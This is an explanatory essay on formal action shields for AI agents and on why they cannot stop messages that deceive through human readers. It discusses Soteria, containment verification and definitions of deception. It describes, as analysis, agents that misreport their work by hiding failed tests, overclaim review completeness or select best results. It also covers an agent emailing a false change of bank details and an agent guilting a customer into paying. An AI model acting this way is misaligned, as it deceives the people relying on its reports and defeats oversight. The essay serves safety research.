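# Why Formal Action Shields Say Little About Messages That Act Through Human Readers

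## What does an action shield check, and what does it guarantee?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing a series of actions, such as opening a valve, running a command, cancelling a booking or sending an email. An action shield, or shield for short, is a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and, following a formal rule, allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Shields are attractive because the part of the system that picks the actions is usually a learned model, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a learned model will do. The rule and the mechanism that applies it can be small, ordinary software, which people know how to prove things about.

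Many of the actions that agents now take are *informational actions*, meaning that their important effects happen because a person reads or hears them and responds. For example, someone might read an email and then pay a bill, drop a complaint or leave a building. A shield's guarantees about these actions depend on what it checks. Researchers worked out what shields should check using water tanks and driving simulators, before anyone tried shields on an email account.

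### The channel between agent and world

Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step t, the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment and picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and returns a reward. An environment of this form is a Markov decision process. The agent tries to find a policy, a way of picking actions, that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

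AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment, is a minimal version of this arrangement, though it is incomputable and so nobody can run it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as receiving the agent's actions on an input tape and writing an observation and a reward on an output tape. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of agents of this family, writes the history of the interaction as a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, where a is an action and e is a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It treats the environment as a rule that takes actions as inputs and gives the probability of the next percept. Nothing else passes between the two, so AIXI can affect the world only by putting a symbol on the environment's input tape.

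Real agents are not separated from their environment in this way, and researchers readily acknowledge this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents such as AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes clean separation and well-defined channels, and this assumption fails for agents that are part of the world they act on. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, but anyone with the right password can overwrite a program on a server.

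The idealisation suits a shield, though. If all of an agent's influence passes through one channel, a filter on that channel controls all of it. But the filter operates on symbols, and predicting a symbol's effects requires some model of what lies beyond the channel.

### A shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute such a filter for a learning agent. The method needs a rule and a description of the environment.

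A trace is the ordered record of everything an agent does and observes during one run. A safety property is a rule that something never happens, and every violation of it shows in a finite opening part of a trace. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for that part, a bad prefix. Once a trace has begun with a bad prefix, nothing that follows can undo the violation. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property, but "somebody eventually cleans the tank" is not, because at any given moment the cleaning may still lie ahead. Most shields handle only safety properties, although the shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also pushes an agent towards things that must eventually happen.

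The running example in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to learn which water levels save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and to spare the valve it must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", the rule looks like this:

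```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The description of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, can be coarse. It leaves out the heater and its energy use, but it must include every behaviour that can occur and is relevant to the rule. Here, that means between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case.

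Alshiekh and colleagues turn the rule and the abstraction into two finite automata and combine them into a game between the environment and the system. The environment chooses the next observation from those the abstraction permits. The system chooses the next action and loses if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, this game has 602 states. A standard algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can always avoid losing, no matter how the environment plays. The shield permits an action exactly when every observation that might follow keeps the game inside the winning region.

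All of that happens before the agent runs. During the run, a "preemptive" shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A "post-posed" shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces only unsafe choices with safe ones.

The finished shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93. A level of 94 is itself harmless, but opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres if nothing flows out. That could raise the level from 94 to 100, which the rule forbids, whereas from 93 it would reach at most 99. At the bottom, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres. The construction solves a game because a simple alarm at the limit would go off too late.

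In return, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every trace the agent, the shield and the environment can jointly produce obeys the rule, during and after training, with any learning algorithm. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. In their driving simulation, the shielded learner never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The guarantee holds only while the shield stays on. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compared agents trained on the computer game Snake with and without a shield. The agents trained with a shield mostly learned policies that were less safe on their own.

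The proof also depends on the abstraction. Suppose the water company raises the pressure, and the inflow reaches 3 litres a second. The agent asks to open the valve at level 93, the shield allows it, and the valve stays open for its three seconds. That brings the total to 102 litres, and the 100-litre tank overflows. The shield made its check correctly. Strictly speaking, the theorem still holds, because the game counts any play in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win for the system, but it doesn't guarantee safety in those cases. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for an approximate model as the main downside of their method, and they argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

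That argument is persuasive, and later work has mostly accepted weaker guarantees in exchange for less demanding models. Könighofer and colleagues compute the probability that an action leads to a violation within the next k steps and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Their agent can still reach a state where every option is bad soon after step k. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that the relevant dynamics are seldom known in practice. They learn a range for each transition probability from samples, and their shield then keeps the risk of violation below a set limit with a chosen confidence. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do without a complete model and train an estimator of whether a whole course of action will finish safely. All these methods still need information about consequences,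 whether from a model, samples or a signal that marks individual steps as unsafe.

### From valves to tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools. Each call has a name and typed arguments. For example, `cancel_reservation(id)` takes a reservation number, and `send_email(to, body)` takes an address and a string of text. The agentic framework, which is the software around the model, turns the model's output into a call and carries it out. The sequence of calls, arguments and results is also a trace, so a shield can check each new call against rules about traces.

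*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this for airline and retail customer service and for work with files and documents. One of its airline rules allows a call to cancel a reservation only after an earlier call has checked that reservation and found that the passenger has not flown any part of it. Another requires the amount of a refund to derive from data returned by an earlier lookup of the reservation. A monitor adds each proposed call to the trace so far and blocks it if the longer trace would break a rule. In tests on 207 tasks with four language models, the system never broke a rule. No competing method avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark.

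A working monitor could hardly score less than 100%, because it blocks whatever breaks the formulas and the evaluation counts breaches of the same formulas. The task completion rate is more informative: with Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, against 56.0% with the best competitor, because Soteria also gives the agent a verified plan to fall back on after a block. This is a real achievement, given one experiment reported in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026). In that experiment, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, since the agents found other unsafe routes.

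A language model drafted the formulas from the policy documents. He and colleagues validated them by hand, and while auditing the results they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. Such errors are normal. Dantas and colleagues consider specification the field's bottleneck, and cite a benchmark on which language models translated plain language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. They also give most of the field's main findings their lowest grade of certainty. The choice of which rules to formalize matters more here. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause, but they looked for rules that govern changes of state and that a monitor can enforce over the trace of tool calls, so a clause telling the agent to be truthful about why it refused a refund would not have received a formula.

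Soteria still depends on an abstraction, in the form of tool contracts. Each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results, and plan verification assumes that these describe the tool accurately. If a result contradicts the postcondition, the system aborts the run because the proof can no longer be trusted. One can write a good contract for an airline database. A contract for `send_email` could require a well-formed address before the call and acceptance by the mail server after it, but both conditions would concern only the mail server.

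### Proving the framework itself

A monitor can fail if the software that runs it is faulty. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore aim to prove a property of the agentic framework without assuming anything about the model inside it, including its training, skill or intentions. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and represent the AI as a procedure with no body. The prover must then allow for the procedure returning any value of its declared type, a technique known as havoc. If the type specifies certain kinds of action and their arguments, the proof must hold for every action of those kinds with every possible argument.

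Moon and Varshney write the policy as a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′). Here s is the system state before the step, a is the action the AI issued, e is the boundary event (the outward effect the framework produces), and s′ is the system state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect. A property is *boundary-enforceable* if one can state it using only typed actions, their arguments, modelled boundary events and system state.

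When a is `send_email(to, body)`, an email policy might allow the event e to be "sent" only if `to` is in the address book stored in s, `body` has at most 2,000 characters, and s records fewer than twenty messages today. If any condition fails, e must be "no effect". If e is "sent", s′ must record one more message than s. This policy would be useful because it keeps an agent from mailing customer records to a stranger and from flooding an inbox, but the only property of `body` it checks is length.

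The proof compares two machines, an abstract model of a safe system and a concrete model of the framework. It needs these facts:

- The abstract machine obeys its policy at every step, for every sequence of actions.
- The two machines start in corresponding states, and for each step of the concrete machine the abstract one has a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state.
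- Whenever the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

The soundness theorem guarantees that every step of any run of the framework is safe, whichever AI drives it. The proof is a short induction that feeds the same actions to the abstract machine and matches the two runs step by step. Every abstract step is safe, so every concrete step is safe too.

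The theorem covers modelled events. To apply it to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney add an assumption called effect exclusivity: every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and is represented by a modelled event. This resembles AIXI's single tape, but here it is a requirement that engineers have to meet. An agent that can open its own network connection violates it, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which confines the process at the operating-system level. By their account, a deployed system can fail in only a few ways: the refinement proof may fail, which Dafny reports; some effect may bypass the interface; or the policy may not capture what people wanted from it.

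Moon and Varshney ran into a small case of the last problem themselves. They tested PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps. A pipeline of language models wrote the specifications, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. For a second workflow, which looked up documents, the specification template had no field for the documents read. In one mode the pipeline left the template's record of tool calls empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was then true because no calls were recorded, and the specification passed all three quality checks that Moon and Varshney had designed. The theorem would also permit a stricter policy than the PocketFlow one, which restricts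 only which tools the agent can call. An agent with `send_email` on its allowlist could write anything to anyone without breaking the rule.

### What the proof leaves out, and what it buys

Moon and Varshney state that truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation are outside their scope, because judging them requires interpreting the meaning of the AI's output, which the boundary-enforceable framing "discards by design". For those properties, they point to methods that work on the model and on the distribution of texts it generates.

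A shield's proof covers every value of the action type, so it holds however capable the model is and whether it is well-meaning or hostile. The proof's conditions are facts about ordinary code that engineers can audit. Testing a model by attacking it covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and training it to behave well covers, at best, the kinds of input that the training assumed. For rules about which files an agent may read or which servers it may contact, such a proof gives about the strongest assurance available.

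The same feature is less reassuring for a message. The proof holds for every permitted `body` because it doesn't distinguish among them, and a more capable model is better at finding one that persuades its reader. Moon and Varshney write that a narrow software interface gives a strong guarantee, but that including a general-purpose shell, through which the agent can run any command, reduces the guarantee to whatever one can say about the shell. A free-text message to a person with authority to act looks rather like that shell. Containment verification is meant to rule out failures such as irreversible financial actions. Suppose a framework gives its agent no payment tool but lets it email the company's accountant. The agent writes that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the accountant logs in under her own name and pays. Effect exclusivity still held, because everything the agent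 did went through the interface, and the recorded event is one email of permitted length to a permitted address.

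## Why can the same approved message be honest in one case and deceptive in another?

The shield checked the delivery of the agent's email to the accountant, but the loss came from what she did after reading it. The change in her beliefs and actions is the email's *reader effect*. A correctly delivered email has no reader effect if it sits unread, and the same email can affect two people in opposite ways.

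A rough test for whether an action is informational is to ask which of its effects would remain if nobody read the text. The company loses money only if somebody reads the email about the bank details. Cancelling an airline reservation isn't mainly an informational action, because the seat is gone even if nobody reads the notice the airline sends afterward. The test also covers some actions that don't look like messages. An agent that titles a bug report "minor", or leaves a document out of a folder that a lawyer is about to review, acts mostly through what somebody will read.

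Reader effects are harder to observe than deliveries. A reader effect is the difference between what a person believes or does after reading a message and what she would have believed or done without it, which can't be observed because she did read it. The accounts show that the accountant paid, but not whether she would have paid without the message.

### Can an agent that only writes do much harm?

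Early work on AI safety mostly focused on actions other than sending messages. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguished "delegate agents", which take physical actions on a person's behalf, from "language agents", which can only produce text. They suggested that researchers had neglected language agents because of a perception that such systems could do little serious harm, and traced that perception to a 2016 paper on AI accidents by Amodei and colleagues.

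Kenton and colleagues disagreed. They granted that an agent that can only write has less control over its environment and is arguably safer. But they warned that it might talk a human gatekeeper into giving it internet access or physical actuators. If it learns from people's feedback, it might also learn to manipulate them into giving more favorable feedback.

Kenton and colleagues already called the line between the two kinds fuzzy, and it has blurred further now that agents have email accounts and payment tools. The harm also doesn't require a gatekeeper like theirs. The agent that wrote to the accountant didn't need new powers, because the accountant already had the login.

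### What Austin's three acts leave to the reader

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with one sentence. In his example, a man says "Shoot her!" to someone. The *locutionary* act is saying these words, with "shoot" meaning shoot and "her" referring to a particular woman. The *illocutionary* act is urging or ordering the listener to shoot. If the man's words persuade the listener, or get the listener to shoot, he has also performed a *perlocutionary* act.

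Arguing differs from convincing in the same way. One can establish that someone argued for a claim without finding out whether anyone came to believe it. Austin also points out that a speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that…" but cannot convince someone by saying "I convince you that…".

A syntactic check covers only part of the locutionary act. Austin divides that act into making sounds, producing words in a grammatical order, and using those words with a definite sense and reference. Someone who reads a Latin sentence aloud without knowing Latin does the first two but not the third. Similarly, a check on the `body` of an email can establish that the text contains the words "the supplier", but not which supplier the agent means.

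Illocutionary acts depend on circumstances as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Some circumstances are easy to record in a database. Only someone with the authority to appoint a treasurer can do so by saying "You are now Treasurer", and a shield can look up whether an agent has authority to approve a refund before letting it write that it approves one. But the shield can't look up whether "we would hate to see you lose your account" is a threat.

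Perlocutionary acts depend on the reader too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* uses the example of a speaker who warns that the ice is thin. The warning may persuade somebody to keep off, or encourage somebody to take a risk. Deceiving is a perlocutionary act, like convincing, because on most definitions a sender hasn't deceived anyone until somebody believes something false. A rule against deception therefore concerns an effect on the reader, but the shield checks only part of the locutionary act.

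### Four passed tests

Suppose a software company has an agent test each new release and email the result to a release manager, who decides whether to ship the release. The email reads "Four tests passed." A good release passes any given test with probability 0.9 and a bad release with probability 0.4, and the test results are independent given the release's quality. The manager initially thinks the release is equally likely to be good or bad. She assumes the email covers every test the agent ran.

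Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, is easiest to apply here with odds. Each pass multiplies the odds that the release is good by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The odds start at 1, so the two possible histories give:

```
Four tests run, four passed:     2.25⁴        ≈ 25.6      belief ≈ 96%
Ten tests run, six failed:       2.25⁴ / 6⁶   ≈ 0.00055   belief ≈ 0.05%
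```

If the agent ran only four tests, the manager's belief rises to 96%, which is what the evidence supports. But suppose the agent ran ten tests, knows that six failed, and leaves out the failures so that the release will ship. The manager's belief still rises to 96%, although the full record would have lowered it to about 0.05%.

The recipient and the text are the same in both cases, so a shield that checks only the email must treat them alike. Adding a perfect detector of false statements wouldn't help, because the sentence is true both times. Kenton and colleagues allow for such cases by arguing that withholding a signal can be deceptive, because people want an aligned AI to cooperate with them.

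Six hidden failures is an extreme example, but two would be enough to change the decision. A full record of four passes and two failures would support a belief of only 42%.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes Owen's InnovationEval case study, in which research agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the task's scope. As with the release email, the problem was selective reporting rather than invented numbers.

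### The same email with a different manager

The calculation also depends on the manager's assumption that the email covers every test. Other managers might know, or wrongly suppose, that the agent reports only passes. Each of them applies Bayes' rule correctly to the same three words:

| What the manager assumes | Her belief that the release is good |
|---|---|
| The agent ran four tests and reports every result | 96% |
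| The agent reports only passes, and is equally likely to have run four tests or ten | 70% |
| The agent reports only passes, and keeps testing until it has four | 50% |
| The agent reports only passes, and ran ten tests | 0.05% |

The 70% comes from averaging over the two possible numbers of tests. A good release yields exactly four passes with probability 0.656 if the agent runs four tests, and almost never if it runs ten. For a bad release, the probabilities are 0.026 and 0.251. The averages are about 0.328 for a good release and 0.138 for a bad one, a ratio of a little over two to one. In the 50% case, the email carries no information, because any release will eventually pass four tests if the agent keeps trying.

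If an agent's email lists four passed tests, a manager who knows that it ran ten and lists only the passes can work out that six failed. The omission doesn't mislead her, and the short email may just be a convention that suits everyone. But if the agent ran only four tests and she still believes it ran ten, the same email leads her to reject a release that is probably good, even if nobody behaved badly.

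The sender's knowledge also matters. If a different agent ran the six failed tests and never passed on the results, the trusting manager would still form the same false belief, but under definitions of deception that require intent, nobody would have deceived her. Whether the email is deceptive can therefore depend on what happened in the tests, what the manager expects and what the agent knows, each of which can change while the text stays the same.

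### The argument from identical views

The shield's *view* is everything that it can observe when it decides: the proposed action, the recorded history and any system state that it receives. Put in terms of views, the example becomes a general argument:

1. A shield's decision depends only on its view. If it also tosses a coin, the view fixes the odds.
2. Two situations can occur that give the shield the same view, although sending the message is deceptive in one and honest in the other.
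3. A shield that stops deception and lets honest messages through must block the message when it is deceptive and allow it when it is honest.
4. Therefore, no shield with this view both stops deception and lets honest messages through.

The argument depends on premise 2, which is a claim about a particular shield in a particular setting. Premises 1 and 3 only say what a shield is and what people want it to do here. For many rules, the premise corresponding to premise 2 is false. For example, two situations with the same `to` field and the same address book can't differ in whether the recipient is in the address book. This is why Moon and Varshney can give proofs for such rules. For deception, the premise is true at least when the shield sees only the email, because the same release email can be honest in one situation and deceptive in another.

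Such pairs would be common with a capable and dishonest agent, because the safest text for it to send is whatever an honest agent would have sent if things had gone well.

One can also put a number on how badly a shield must do. Let h be the probability of the honest situation and d the probability of the deceptive one, and suppose that the shield, given the view they share, blocks with probability b. It errs by blocking an honest message or by allowing a deceptive one:

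```
error = h·b + d·(1 − b) ≥ min(h, d)
```

The error is a weighted average of h and d, so it can't be less than the smaller of them. If 1,000 cases with this view contain 900 honest emails and 100 deceptive ones, a shield that allows them all makes 100 mistakes, and one that blocks them all makes 900. A shield that tosses a fair coin makes 500 mistakes on average, and no rule can average fewer than 100.

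This bound should not reassure anyone when deception is rare, because the shield that does best in the example lets every email through and prevents no deception. It is better to consider two rates separately: the share of deceptive emails that the shield misses (1 − b) and the share of honest emails that it blocks (b). These always add up to 100%, so a shield that catches half of the deceptive emails also blocks half of the honest ones. Guaranteeing that no deceptive email with this view ever gets through, as the water tank's shield guarantees that the tank never overflows, would require blocking all the honest ones too.

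In practice, views often carry some evidence without settling the matter. For this broader case, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that, given any fixed information a shield has before an action takes effect, there is a lowest achievable rate of wrongly blocked actions for each rate of missed violations. No rule, combination of rules or wrapper that uses the same information can do better. The theorem concerns a single decision and assumes that the shield's choices don't influence the information it receives. The limit comes from missing information, so faster computers wouldn't help. This is a separate problem from undecidability, which means that no program can answer certain questions in every case.

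### Give the shield the test log

The obvious reply to premise 2 is to give the shield more information. If the agent runs its tests through the interface that the shield monitors, the shield's trace may already contain all ten results. The shield can then tell whether the agent ran four tests or ten, so its records of the original two situations are no longer identical.

Ray's theorem partly supports this reply. Additional information never worsens the best achievable trade-off and sometimes improves it. Ray also tested how well language models use such information, with 123 pairs of tool calls. In each pair, the action and the text of the instruction behind it were identical, but one instruction came from the trusted user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge ranked a pair correctly if it rated the unauthorized call as riskier. Because the actions were identical, no judge could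 beat 50% from the action alone. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked 96.7% of the pairs correctly, one with 3 billion ranked 56.1% correctly, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%. The pairs concern authorization rather than deception, but they show that the right context can make identical actions easy to tell apart if the judge is good enough to use it.

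Engineers are already building checks of this kind. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, handles the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice" partly with ordinary rules about which file the agent reads and who receives the email. It also asks a language model, given the document and the proposed email, to answer yes or no on whether the summary is faithful. An attacker might trick the model into answering yes, but the ordinary rules would still limit the agent to one email to Alice.

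The best evidence for the objection comes from a test much like the release example. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. They then used the record of tool calls to establish which files' contents had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had missed at least one file. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete, and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap but made no explicit false claim. A review that mentions no gap is what one would want from an agent that had opened every file, so the text alone couldn't show which reports were misleading. A language model given both the text and the record could at least sort the reports into those categories.

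In that task, the user had asked for a review of every file, so any file left out was a relevant omission, but most reports have no such checklist. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and found that an agent's final report referred to only about one in eleven of its actions. The proportion was much the same whether or not the session later needed human correction. A rule that blocked every report with omissions would block nearly all reports, and few people would want that, because readers ask for a report so they don't have to read the log.

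The shield therefore has to identify which omissions matter. Suppose the six failures came from an earlier build, and the agent then fixed the bug and ran four tests on the new one. "Four tests passed" may then be a fair report on the release, even though the log contains ten results. A better log would include the build numbers, but somebody would still have to work out what they imply for the manager's decision. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a language model compared claims in the agents' reports with the logged actions. The model accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human coder judged unsupported. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring every report to include all the test results, even those the agent considers irrelevant.

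Even a perfect reading of the log doesn't show what the manager knows. One manager may have the full test results open on another screen while another relies on the email. The message and the log are the same for both, so premise 2 holds again for the wider view. This problem is tolerable in the release example, because the shield can assume that the manager knows only what she reads in the email and require it to mention the failures, even though some sentences will be redundant.

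The more serious limit is that some facts are not in any log, such as whether the supplier really changed its bank details. The agent's log might contain a genuine notice or a forged one, and the two could look the same. Giving the shield a complete log works well against false or selective accounts of the agent's own work. It helps much less with claims about the rest of the world, or with messages that mislead only because of what a particular reader already believes.

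### Is the harm the reader's own act?

One could also defend the shield by arguing that the harm falls outside its scope. The agent sent an email, but the accountant paid and the manager shipped, and both had the authority to refuse. On this view, what people do with a message is their own act, and a rule for agents should cover only the sending.

This is partly right. People want agents to influence them through warnings, evidence and arguments, and an agent that was held responsible for every decision its readers made could hardly write anything useful. If the agent had reported all ten results and the manager had shipped the release anyway, most people would blame the manager.

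Austin's remarks on action make a sharp division harder to maintain. He observes that a description of an act can include more or fewer of its consequences. We might say that a man moved his trigger finger, pulled the trigger, fired a gun or shot the donkey, and all of these may be correct. A record of boundary events includes only the finger movement. Austin also allows a description to include the result of another person's decision, listing "He got me to shoot her" among the things the speaker did. The listener still shot her, and both can bear responsibility.

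A defender of the objection can fairly reply that these observations describe how people talk about actions and don't settle who is to blame, since the accountant, unlike the donkey, had a choice.

The manager chose to ship a release that, as far as she could tell, was 96% likely to be good. The agent had hidden the evidence that put the chance at 0.05%, so she never chose to take that risk. She based her decision on a false belief, and it would be odd to excuse the agent by appealing to her judgement when the agent had deprived her of what she needed to exercise it. A reader's share of the blame does grow with what she could easily have checked. If company policy required the accountant to phone the supplier about any change of bank details and she didn't bother, she is partly at fault, but that hardly makes the agent's email honest.

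The objection thus holds when the reader had a fair chance to decide for herself, but not when the agent deceived her. The shield would have to tell these cases apart to apply the objection, and the release email is the same in both. Besides, the company installed the shield to prevent certain losses, and it loses the same amount of money whether the agent or the accountant is at fault.

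## What would a shield have to forbid: deception, manipulation or influence?

A company that wants its shield to stop emails like the one about the four passed tests has to write a formal rule. "No deceptive emails" isn't one until somebody specifies exactly which emails are deceptive. The company could also forbid manipulation, which includes exploiting guilt and fear and can leave all of the reader's beliefs true. Or it could forbid the agent from influencing its readers at all. These rules differ in the information a shield would need to apply them.

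### Deception in a war game

Ward, Everitt and colleagues gave an exact definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition with an example small enough to work through by hand.

The definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Nature sets the chance variables, the players set the decision variables, and the utility variables give the players' payoffs. The arrows into a decision show what the player knows when making it, and the player's policy can use only that knowledge. Once the policies and nature's draws are fixed, every variable has a single value, so one can replay the same situation with one thing changed.

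In the example, a signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S knows its type, but the target T doesn't. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

Suppose that T attacks if S retreats and holds back if S defends. A weak S then faces the first two of these payoffs:

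```
Defend, and T holds back:                          2 + 0 = 2
Retreat, and T attacks:                            0 + 1 = 1
Retreat, if T were certain to hold back anyway:    2 + 1 = 3
```

A weak S therefore defends, just as a strong one does. T can't tell them apart, and because S is strong nine times out of ten, T does best by sparing any S that defends. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

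The definition of deception rests on definitions of belief and intention:

- T believes a proposition if T acts as though T had observed that it is true, and would have acted differently on observing that it is false.
- S intentionally causes an outcome if getting that outcome is S's reason for choosing its policy over an alternative. Roughly, if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, S would be willing to switch.
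- S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it.

By this definition, a weak S deceives T about whether S is strong. T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong, but it would attack if it saw that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S intends T to hold back, because the third payoff shows that if T were certain not to attack, S would rather follow the honest policy and retreat. S doesn't believe that it is strong, because it has seen that it is weak.

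These definitions refer only to behaviour, including what each player would do if circumstances changed. That suits AI systems, because developers can rerun a model in altered circumstances, but they can't do the same with a human reader.

The last condition requires only that S doesn't believe the proposition, so an agent that never ran the tests and has no idea whether they would pass can deceive a manager by reporting that they did. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes broad agreement on a narrower idea of deception, in which the sender believes the claim is false.

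### Deception without intention

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to say that a language model intends to mislead. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, therefore define deception by its effects. They call a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, allowing for the limits of human rationality.
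- That belief differs from the sender's own.

Suppose an agent that earns reward for each shipped release writes "the tests passed", meaning only today's tests. The manager thinks it means all the tests and ships the release. The message is deceptive by the functional definition, because the agent gains from the manager's misunderstanding, but not by Ward and colleagues' definition if the agent would have written the same sentence even with the release certain to ship.

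The definitions also differ on lies that happen to be true. Suppose an agent thinks a release is bad but tells the manager it is good, and the release turns out to be good. This isn't deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, because the manager never had a false belief. It is deception under the functional definition, provided the agent gains, because that definition compares the manager's belief with the agent's and not with the facts. The functional definition therefore still depends on the sender's state of mind, even though it drops intention.

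In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that such definitions are too coarse to explain why a model misled somebody. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and conceals it, which looks like deceit even though the effect on the user played no part in causing the concealment. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for outputs that misrepresent what the system knows and by which the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective.

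One of Shkolnikov's experiments tests whether a model's answer depends on the chance to mislead. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trader who had received a secret tip about a merger. A question then asked whether the trader had received non-public information, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it picked one. That preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager didn't know about the tip than when the manager already knew. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. Shkolnikov concludes that the reader's knowledge influenced the models' preferences, but does not conclude that either model had a deceptive aim of its own.

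These results come from one independent researcher and cover two models, but the method shows that evidence about mechanisms requires more than the message itself. Shkolnikov needed the models' internal scores and a second version of the story with a better-informed manager, neither of which is available to a shield that checks one email to one manager.

The functional approach is the better starting point for preventing losses, since the coin-tossing machine misleads its user as thoroughly as a schemer would. The mechanism matters for predicting later reports. The machine produces false reports at the same rate for every reader, whereas an agent that responds to what its reader knows will tend to mislead the readers who are least able to notice.

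### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because someone can manipulate a person without causing a false belief. They found no agreed definition of manipulation and instead describe four axes on which definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel her fitness app, and the app's agent replies, "Your coach has kept a place free for you every morning this month." This is true. She feels so guilty that she pays for another year and never uses the app.

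The agent has an *incentive* to influence her if this increases its reward in training, perhaps because the company rewards it for keeping customers. But an agent may never learn to act on an incentive, and Carroll and colleagues note that an untrained system with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving very manipulatively without one.

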